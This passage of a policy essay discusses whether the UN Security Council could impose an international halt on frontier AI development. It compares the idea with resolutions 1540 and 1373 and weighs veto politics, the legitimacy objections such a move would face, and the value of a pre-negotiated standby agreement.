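Critics replied that the Council was legislating. It usually deals with particular conflicts, but resolution 1540 imposed general and permanent duties on countries that had never negotiated them. The five permanent members had also discussed the text among themselves for months before the ten elected members saw a draft. India warned that the Council was upsetting the balance between itself and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected to lawmaking by a body in which five states have vetoes, though it voted for the resolution after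 changes to the text.

These complaints would be much stronger against an AI halt. Resolution 1540 required states to stop criminals from doing something that almost no government defended, whereas a resolution on AI would require governments to stop their own companies from doing something legal and profitable. The United States and China could also veto any later attempt to enforce it against them. Many countries would see this as a version of the NPT that they had no right to stay out of.

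Legal duties don't guarantee compliance either. North Korea has repeatedly tested nuclear weapons in defiance of Council resolutions. A resolution would mainly help governments that were willing to act but needed a legal basis, such as a chip-supplying country that wanted to justify an export ban to its own companies.

The Council's action would be easier to defend if it extended a text that most states had already accepted. The Council did this in 2001. The General Assembly had adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in 1999, but only four states had ratified it by the time of the 11 September attacks. Seventeen days later, the Council passed resolution 1373, which made some of the convention's main duties binding on all states and urged them to join it. Elsig and Milewicz report that the number of signatories rose from 42 to 131 within three months of the attacks, although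 many were slow to ratify.

The convention shows how useful a finished text can be when governments suddenly want to act, although it was not a standby agreement. The Council could move so quickly partly because diplomats had already argued about the definitions. Complaints that the Council was legislating were also weaker in 2001 than in 2004, partly because every UN member had been able to help write the convention and almost everybody wanted action after the attacks.

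The same sequence could work for AI. States would first settle a standby agreement and open it to all countries. If a serious incident persuaded the major powers to activate it, a UN Security Council resolution could extend the halt to countries that had not joined. France, Britain and Russia would each have to let the resolution pass, so they would need to accept the terms beforehand. France has its own frontier developer and once refused a test ban that three other powers had written. If the United States and China left France out of the drafting, it could block the resolution they were counting on.
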